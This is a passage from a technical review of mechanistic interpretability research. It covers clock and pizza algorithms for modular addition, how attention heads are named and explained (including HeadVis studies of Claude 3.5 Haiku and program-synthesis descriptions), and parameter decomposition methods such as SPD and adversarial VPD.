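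Zhong and colleagues also trained models with a blend of constant and learned attention. Models with more learned attention were more likely to use the clock, though wider models needed a larger share of it to do so. Some models seemed to use clocks at some frequencies and pizzas at others. Only about a third of the one-layer models that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those models add.

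### One algorithm or two?

Several later papers argue that clock and pizza are versions of the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare this shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number below 91. If they are 3 and 10, the number can only be 10.

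Although a prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, each frequency still sorts the numbers into groups whose members it can barely tell apart, as frequency 14 does with answers that differ by 8. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and only the right answer fits them all. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed that pattern over a wide range of moduli. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding instead used every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues could not explain why.

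This description is general enough to include both clock and pizza, so it can't show that the two work alike in detail. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim. They start from the finding that a neuron in the first MLP layer receives approximately

```
cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)
```

where φ and φ′ are phases, which shift the waves. If the two phases are equal, the neuron's input depends only on the midpoint of a and b, as in a pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons at that frequency together keep the positions of a and b separate.

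They trained 703 models of each of four types. The phases were mostly close to equal whether attention was constant or learned. They also examined a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the inputs to the neurons at one frequency, and those inputs formed the disc expected of a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

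That conclusion seems too strong. In the models with learned attention, some neurons did receive a term in a + b that the heads had already produced by multiplication, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak non-linearity. Zhong and colleagues' two measurements gave overlapping values for the two types of model, but the averages still differed. The two types probably differ only in how much of the multiplication the heads do and how much they leave to the MLP. This agrees with the original study, where the heads multiplied at only two of the five frequencies.

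He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how an MLP can do the multiplying, using a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron produces the right wave plus two unwanted ones. The unwanted waves depend on the neuron's phase, and since the phases are spread evenly around the circle, they cancel when the network adds up its neurons. What remains still has a factor that depends on a − b, here cos²(w(a−b)/2). If the network uses all frequencies equally and its neurons square their inputs, the logits are proportional to

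```
−1 + p/2 (if c = a+b) + p/4 (if c = 2a) + p/4 (if c = 2b),   all modulo p
```

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, this gives 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 3 and for 1 (the remainders of 10 and 8), and −1 for the rest. The network's strongest wrong answers are at twice each input, which the clock formula does not predict.

The neurons in He and colleagues' trained network set negative numbers to zero, as in most of the models above, rather than squaring their inputs. When He and colleagues replaced this operation after training, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to about 4 per cent, the level of guessing among 23 answers, with the identity or the cube. So the network depends on the part of the operation that treats x and −x alike, as the pizza algorithm does.

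Sager and colleagues' networks have no attention either, yet their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the clock side. Those networks have separate input weights for a and b, so their neurons can use a different phase for each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similarly high values in their own networks of this kind, and argue that the measurement detects unequal phases. A high value therefore doesn't show that attention does the multiplying. To support that claim, a researcher still has to read the heads' matrices.

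The number of neurons that carry out the algorithm can also vary. Sager and colleagues raised the effective number in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256 by changing only how training distributes updates among neurons. They tested both networks and found the same periodic computation. The shape of the weights can vary too, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports input weights that follow square waves instead of smooth ones.

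Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both put numbers on circles, combine them at a few frequencies and add up the scores. The more detailed description is more useful for mapping an algorithm onto weights, because it specifies where the multiplication happens and which pairs will have the weakest scores.

### Why this case was tractable

Nanda and colleagues could run their model on all 12,769 inputs, so there were no untested inputs on which a head might behave differently. They could plot a neuron's activation on every input as a 113-by-113 grid. The small number of inputs also makes formal proofs about models of this kind more practical.

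The task's mathematical structure was also known in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that sines and cosines are the natural coordinates for addition modulo p, because adding a constant to a number only rotates its position at each frequency. In these coordinates, a few waves can represent the whole addition table. The same change of coordinates made the matrices much easier to read, reducing W_E from 113 apparently unrelated columns to a handful of frequencies.

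Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. Knowing the mathematics of a task can also suggest an algorithm that a larger model doesn't use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours with one shared base-ten mechanism, rather than using, for example, a separate seven-point clock for weekdays.

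## Naming what a head does across all inputs

Unlike the addition model, a language model has too many possible inputs to run them all, so researchers usually study a head on one task and name it after what it does there. The name can be too narrow if the task shows only one case of a more general behaviour, or incomplete if the head does unrelated things on other text.

### Names that come from one task

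Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a negative name mover because it lowers the logits of names. It was also called an "anti-induction" head because, on repeated random tokens, it lowers the logit of the token that induction would predict. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained both behaviours with one rule in *Copy Suppression*. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

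The head's matrices support this rule. McDougall and colleagues gave the QK circuit a query that stood for "the model is about to predict this token". For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the same token's key scored highest. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token put its own logit among the ten that the head's OV circuit lowers most. When they removed everything the head does on ordinary web text except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. The rule does not specify exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

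Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", but they also do things their name doesn't cover. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test passes each item through the first MLP and the head's OV circuit, then checks whether the next item gets the highest logit of any item in the sequence. A successor head has to pass for more than half of the items.

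Gould and colleagues then examined where the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B helps on ordinary text. Counting up from an earlier item accounted for only 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to write acronyms (after "Microsoft Test Manager (" it helps predict "MT"), copy earlier tokens, and predict numbers larger than an earlier one. The OV test could not have shown how often the head does each of these.

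Heads with several roles seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small have multiple unrelated roles. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. On passages from four novels, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head's main operation accounted for 23 per cent of its attention.

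That percentage excludes attention sinks, tokens that a head attends to when it has nothing useful to add. The first token of a text is a typical sink. Sinks received about 60 per cent of all attention in the novels.

Most of Oskin's operations describe how far back a head attends. A head that always attends to the answer to a question, wherever it is, would seem spread across many operations even though it has one function. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads were classified as almost purely local. The census is good evidence that simple positional names rarely fit, but weaker evidence that most heads have several functions.

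Cho and colleagues propose placing each head in a continuous space according to its main singular directions, instead of sorting heads into named types. The distance between two heads in this space correlated only weakly with how similarly they attend, so the space can't yet replace descriptions of what heads do.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

To describe a head more generally, one needs to know which properties of the text it responds to. Kamath and colleagues get these from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Write f_m for the direction of feature m, a_m for its activation at the query position and b_m for its activation at the key position. Then

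```
x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m + bias + error
x_j = Σ_n b_n f_n + bias + error

score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n) + terms with a bias or an error
```

The double sum omits the usual division by a square root. Each term belongs to one query feature and one key feature. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the virtual weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Listing the largest terms explains why the head scored that position highly.

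The head's output can be split in a similar way. If g_m is the direction of a feature in the next layer and c_m is its activation, the contribution to it from feature n at the attended position is

```
A(i, j) · b_n · c_m · (g_mᵀ W_OV f_n)
```

This pairs a value feature, which the head reads, with an output feature, which it writes towards.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One strong QK pair matched "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", as literal induction requires. Another matched "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. Pairs that mixed features from these two matches contributed little, so each match added separately to the heads' attention to "Sue". On a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of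 a few per cent of the heads, which made the model predict generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

Attribution explains a score, but attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher, and the terms for B alone would not reveal this. The terms also depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, and they explain only one pair of positions in one text. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable low-rank components.

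### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In May 2026 Luger and colleagues introduced HeadVis, a tool that combines feature attribution with a view of each head's behaviour across many inputs. A researcher picks a head, looks at the passages where it attends most strongly in a large sample of text, and guesses what they have in common. The researcher then tests the guess with specially written sentences and attribution on single examples.

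In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of the tool with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. People can also run the tool on their own models, but the code that Luger and colleagues released needs a trained set of features for the attribution step.

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku begins with induction. Some heads in the middle layers do a "fuzzy" version that matches related things instead of identical tokens. In a poem, one of them attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main QK pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The main OV pair turns "this is a line break" into "say a line break", just as in literal induction, so only the QK side is fuzzy. Other matches link words across languages, antonyms, or "aunt" and "uncle". The standard induction score is based on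 repeated tokens, so it misses all of these.

One head in an early layer does three things. Researchers already knew that it helps measure line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same with years, which the tokeniser splits in two, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776.

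To check whether the head treats these cases differently, Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in every plot. The head therefore probably does three separate jobs, but the plots don't prove it, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. A stronger test would split the head into three, one for each job, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

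A head can do unrelated jobs without superposition because it can write in many directions, so later components can distinguish its outputs without using those of other heads. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several jobs, later components need the outputs of other neurons to determine which one is active.

When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, they found unexpectedly that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. Attribution on individual examples had paired "1" with the three digits that followed, which suggested that the behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When a head's role depends on something with few possible values, all of them are worth trying.

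The answer-selection head was harder to describe. Kamath and colleagues found it in multiple-choice questions, where it matches "about to give an answer" with "correct answer" and copies the answer's label. But none of the passages where it attends most strongly are multiple-choice questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, its OV circuit always copies something from the attended token, while its QK circuit matches different features in different settings, such as classifying sentiment or following a conversation between two speakers. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud.

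Luger and colleagues then looked at which other features resemble "correct answer" after the head's key matrix transforms them. The closest ones also mark content as relevant, though they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature all concern years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, finding the content that the model is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test on the rest because almost any token that a head attends to could count as relevant.

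The last of the four heads seems to attend to the item that doesn't belong with the others. In a list of countries that includes Zambia and is followed by "Europe", it attends from "Europe" to Zambia. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each name five cities and place them all in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98 per cent of these sentences, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five at random.

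The head attends more to foreign cities mainly because a country's query gives low scores to the keys of its own cities. With the averages subtracted, the query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with those keys and 0.01 with the keys of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign.

The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. Some passages where the head is active have nothing to do with places, and others mention only places from the same region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". Attribution showed that "a" carried a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had copied it there from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule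 predicts.

Luger and colleagues also tried the 51 other African countries, and the median attention was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so whether the countries differ is only part of what determines the head's attention. The sentences about cities show that the mechanism is real but not how much of the head's behavior it explains. The researchers think it is only part of what the head does with places.

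### Roles written as code

A program is easier to check on new text than a phrase such as "relevant content". Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The procedure was:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record the head's attention patterns.
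2. Summarise the strongest connections between tokens and give them to Claude Sonnet 4 with the sentences they came from.
3. Ask for a Python function that predicts the head's whole attention pattern from the text alone. It can use standard software for analysing grammar.
4. Score the function, show Claude its best and worst predictions, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on held-out text.

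This produced 1,664 programs for about $150. Hayes and colleagues then compared each head with all the programs written for that model and chose the best-fitting one.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), which measures how much two attention patterns overlap. If A is the head's real pattern and Â is the program's prediction, then

```
IoU(A, Â) = Σ_ij min(A(i, j), Â(i, j)) / Σ_ij max(A(i, j), Â(i, j))
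```

Suppose a head divides its attention between three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all of it on the first. Taking the smaller of the two values at each token gives a total of 0.7, and taking the larger gives 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 54 per cent. This is lower than the share of attention the program places correctly, which is 70 per cent. Similarly, an IoU of 69 per cent means that about 82 per cent of the attention is in the right place.

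| Model | Heads | Mean IoU, best program | The same, in the appendix | Mean IoU, program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 79% | not given | not given |

The best programs beat random and uniform attention in every model. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, had the worst fit. The larger models scored higher, and Hayes and colleagues think this may be because each head in a larger model has a narrower role. The scores would also be higher if heads in the larger models put more of their attention on sinks.

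### Replacing heads with programs

A program can match a head's attention without capturing what affects the model's output. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced heads with their programs, starting with those that had the highest IoU. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. This test used TinyStories, the same collection used to produce the programs.

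They also replaced the same heads in two other ways. In one, they gave each head a randomly chosen program from a different category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent by the time they had replaced the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads. This shows that the choice of program matters, but it is a weak test, because a wrong program makes a head copy information from places it normally ignores. Oskin similarly found that, in two layers of Mistral-7B, moving a head's attention from sinks to recent tokens did more harm than removing the head. The categories in Hayes and colleagues' test also overlapped more than intended.

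Setting each head's output to zero (zero ablation) did less damage than using the wrong programs, so zero ablation is the more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, the chosen programs did better than zero ablation at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of the first heads to be replaced are attention sinks, whose removal barely affects the model.

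The same problem affects their tests on multiple-choice questions. Programs could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with little loss of accuracy, but in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, deleting the heads worked about as well until roughly half of GPT-2's and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. The accuracy scores for these two models are therefore weak evidence that the programs are right.

A program can also get a high IoU while missing the part of a head's behaviour that matters. If a head puts all its attention on the first token at 95 per cent of positions and does something useful at the other 5 per cent, a program that always attends to the first token would get an IoU of 0.90 and miss the head's entire function. Programs of this kind fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and some of the heads they fit in Llama occasionally do something else. It would help to compare every chosen program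 with one that always attends to the first token, both on IoU and in the replacement test.

For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Some reuse is expected, since many heads may behave alike and the search had hundreds of programs to choose from. But in TinyLlama, the programs had a mean IoU of only 28 per cent on the heads they were written for, so Claude was mostly unable to work out a head's behaviour from its examples. The final match comes largely from the search, and it may capture the general type of pattern but miss what is particular to the head.

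Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only where a head attends. Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention pattern and left W_V and W_O unchanged, so the original weights still determined what each head wrote. The same program could predict that name mover 9.9 and head 10.7 both attend to "Mary", but not that they have opposite effects on the logit for "Mary".

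## Splitting the weights when a head is the wrong unit

The line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does three jobs, but identifying them doesn't show which of its weights do each one. In other cases, several heads share one job and none does all of it. Parameter decomposition tries to solve both problems by ignoring the boundaries between heads. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, only a few of which should be needed for any one input.

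### Rank-one pieces

The simplest piece of a matrix has rank one, which means that it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. If piece c reads from V_c and writes to U_c, then

```
W   = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ
W x = Σ_c (V_c · x) U_c
```

Each piece is called a parameter subcomponent, or subcomponent for short. The number V_c · x is its activation, and a subcomponent with an activation of zero adds nothing to the output for that input.

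Singular value decomposition gives a sum of the same form, but its directions must be at right angles to each other, so it can't have more terms than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition allows more terms, at any angle. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, give the example of a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions. Parameter decomposition finds five subcomponents in the first matrix, one for each feature, whereas singular value decomposition could find only two terms and would have to mix features.

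A matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in endless ways, so the method needs more conditions. The pieces must add up to the original matrix. Each input should require as few of them as possible, and removing any combination of the others should leave the network's output unchanged. Each piece should be simple, since otherwise the whole network would qualify as a single piece.

### The first two methods

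*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which appeared in early 2025, was impractical. Each APD component spanned every matrix in the network, so each took up as much memory as the network itself. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, added up the top k, and trained that sum to reproduce the network's output. Gradients are often poor estimates of importance, and researchers had to guess k in advance. Even in toy models, APD found the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings.

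Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which need far less memory than the components used in attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). SPD trains a function to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input without changing the model's output, then tests the predictions by removing random amounts of them. It recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model tested, including two that were too hard for APD.

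Random removal turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging way to remove subcomponents that supposedly didn't matter, and could make the output worse than random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore makes this search part of training, in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### What VPD trains

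VPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance, g, at every token position. If g is 1, removing the subcomponent there changes the output, and if g is 0, removing all or part of it does not. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so VPD trains a second network, together with the subcomponents, to predict g from the model's activations.

The causal importance limits how much of a subcomponent the tests may remove. A mask m multiplies each subcomponent:

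```
m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,   with r_c anywhere from 0 to 1
W′  = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + r Δ
Δ   = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ
```

A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. With g = 0.4 the mask can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and with g = 0 it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Δ is the part of W that the subcomponents miss. Including it makes the sum exact, and its causal importance is always zero, so the model should work without it.

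Two of the five loss terms use the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

```
random       = average KL divergence, with random values of r
adversarial  = average KL divergence, with the r values that make it largest
importance   = (1/N) Σ_c s_c
frequency    = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)
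remainder    = average squared entry of Δ

where s_c = the sum of g_cᵖ over all N token positions

total = 0.5 × random + 0.5 × adversarial + 0.0002 × importance
        + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × remainder
```

The **random** loss tests typical removals and stops training from stalling early on. The **adversarial** loss tests the worst removal found by gradient ascent on r, which takes a few steps on each batch of text and continues from where it stopped on the previous batch.

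Without the importance loss, the second network could satisfy both tests by setting every g to 1. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss at p = 2 but 0.40 at p = 0.4, so minimizing the loss favors pushing small values all the way to zero.

The **frequency** loss separates unrelated jobs that happen to share one rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such sharing in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its activation was positive and another when it was negative. Suppose such a subcomponent has g = 1 at 32 of 64 token positions. Splitting it into two that each have g = 1 at 16 positions leaves the importance loss at 0.5 but lowers the frequency loss from 2.5 to 2.0.

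The **remainder** loss keeps Δ small. Without it, Δ could contain complicated computations, because it can have any rank. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that these are the best choices, and they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

### Why "any combination" is stricter than "all at once"

Suppose that on some input the rest of the network gives a token a logit of 3. Subcomponent A adds 5 to this logit and subcomponent B subtracts 5.

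| A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 3 |
| Removed | Removed | 3 |
| Removed | Kept | −2 |
| Kept | Removed | 8 |
| Kept | Half removed | 5.5 |

A test that removes everything unimportant at once compares only the first two rows, so A and B could both get a causal importance of zero. VPD also tests the other rows, where the logit changes, so it must count both as important. The resulting description is longer but more accurate, since the model does compute both contributions on this input.

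The stricter test also rules out decompositions that have nothing to do with the model. For example, someone could invent a separate component for each training text, with weights that give the right output on that text, and label it important only for that text. One more component could make the total equal the original weights. Removing all the unimportant components at once would then leave a perfect output on every training text, even though the decomposition would be a lookup table of the training data. This decomposition fails when a test leaves some of the unimportant components switched on.

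For the same reason, explanations of separate inputs should combine. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and a second set explains it on another, a model with both sets should still give both outputs. Otherwise, no number of explained examples would explain the whole model.

### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a model with 67 million weights and four layers of six heads each. They left out the embedding and unembedding and decomposed the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 had a causal importance above zero at any one position. Singular value decomposition of the same matrices would give 18,432 terms.

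They then measured the model's loss under different masks, always without the remainder:

| What the model runs on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
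| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original training at which the model had the same loss. With only the subcomponents that VPD classes as important, the model does as well as it did after 11.8 per cent of its training, so the rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 looks small but represents a large drop in quality. Random masks, which keep half of each unimportant subcomponent on average, give a lower loss than removing these subcomponents entirely, so they evidently still do something useful. Few papers on other methods report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a figure of 10 per cent for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though it is difficult to compare such different models.

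They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few features at a time. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. VPD's other advantage is that the number of subcomponents in use barely depends on the number allowed. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) as the number allowed went from half to four times the original, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

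The subcomponents vary more than their number does when the decomposition is repeated from different random starting points. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read from and 0.48 for those they write to. Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13, and one kind of transcoder scores 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally faithful decompositions of the same network.

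### One job spread over several heads

VPD treats the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same with the keys. A single subcomponent can therefore write to the queries of several heads. Its write direction consists of six blocks of 128 numbers, one for each head. Write U_c^h for the block of query subcomponent c that belongs to head h, and U_d^h for the same block of key subcomponent d. The head's attention score, without the usual division by a square root, is then

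```
score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c · x_i) (U_c^hᵀ R(j − i) U_d^h) (V_d · x_j)
```

where R(j − i) is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two positions. Each term is the data-dependent interaction strength of one query-key pair on one text. If the activations are 4 and 2, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair adds 4 to the first head's score and 1.6 to the second's.

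The static interaction strength measures the pair without using a particular text. It leaves out the two activations, multiplies each U by the length of its V, and uses the sign that each activation usually has. Plotting it against distance shows at which distances the pair tends to attract attention.

In layer 1, the second of four, head 1 is the clearest previous-token head and gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the token before. Most other heads in the layer also favour recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this preference to a pair of subcomponents that works across heads, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. They are causally important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent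 tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no clear difference.

The heads may share this job because each can copy only a limited amount of information. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts of the residual stream these heads' OV circuits read from overlapped about as much as they would for random matrices, or slightly less. This suggests that the heads copy different information from the same recent tokens, although the differences were small.

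The same query subcomponent also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and head 4 attends to boundaries much further back.

In a more selective example, query subcomponent 308 responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. Its activation is high on most of these verbs, but its causal importance is usually high only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and not after words like "she" or "they". This is because it interacts most strongly with key subcomponent 218, which responds to "it", and key subcomponent 485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Neither key is active after "she", so the query has no key to match.

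Together these three subcomponents detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", mostly through head 3 but also through head 5. The detector makes mistakes because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for the detector, which consists of interaction strengths and example texts, is weaker than the evidence for the previous-token pair, where removing a subcomponent had the predicted effect.

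### Following one prediction through the model

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They trained new causal importances for this one prediction, keeping the subcomponents fixed. Six subcomponents were enough when the only test was to remove all the unimportant ones at once. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the attention in layer 3, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six left, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

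This explanation fails when some of the other subcomponents are restored, though it looks excellent without them. With the worst masks that a four-step search could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Adding such a search to the training as an adversary gave a graph of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't account for how the model suppresses other words.

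Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects many published circuits, because most search methods don't test removals against an adversary. This is a serious concern for circuits presented as complete accounts of a behaviour. The larger graph may also be wrong, since some of its 150 subcomponents may be there only to cancel small effects that the search would otherwise exploit.

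Parts of the smaller account held up in the full model. Removing one of the gender subcomponents, in layer 3's attention output matrix, changed the top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the search again found six subcomponents, and using them on the princess sentence also produced "his". The male pronoun therefore seems to be the model's default.

These graphs use gradients to show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text. They don't give the function that connects the two, so nobody could run a graph as a program. Most of what is missing is in the MLPs, where many subcomponents feed into the same neurons and a non-linear operation combines them.

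### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing the direction it writes to should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in layer 2's second MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but not to the same character elsewhere. They rewrote one of them, number 2359, to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in ":o".

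The edit requires no training. It replaces the write direction U with −α u / ‖u‖, where u is the direction for "o" in the unembedding and α sets the strength. This subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign is needed to raise the logit of "o".

They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. For a given probability of "o", they measured how much each method changed the predictions on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, and on text in general. LoRA trained on 10 examples changed predictions on the surrounding tokens less than the hand edit did, but changed those on general text more. With 947 examples, LoRA changed both less than the hand edit did.

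The hand edit worked, but it was not the most precise way to change the model. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit is possible. The edit is mainly useful as a test of the decomposition, since the researchers predicted its effect from what the subcomponent reads and writes.

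### How much robustness to demand

VPD's central promise is that one can remove unimportant subcomponents in any combination, and the decomposition keeps this promise only against a weak search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model after searches of different lengths:

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.26 | 40.22 |

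A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than that, even though the search has changed only the parts that supposedly don't matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 200 unimportant subcomponents affect a logit, half adding 0.1 each and half subtracting 0.1 each. Together their effects cancel, and random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.4, but a search that keeps all the positive ones and removes all the negative ones shifts it by 10. Superposition would produce small effects like these, and most people would not want to count all 200 subcomponents as part of the algorithm.

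They suggest that how robust a decomposition needs to be depends on its use. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology needs the decomposition to withstand that removal on the texts that matter, and will probably never encounter the very rare combination that breaks it. They admit that this answer is not fully satisfying, and that they don't know whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the model.

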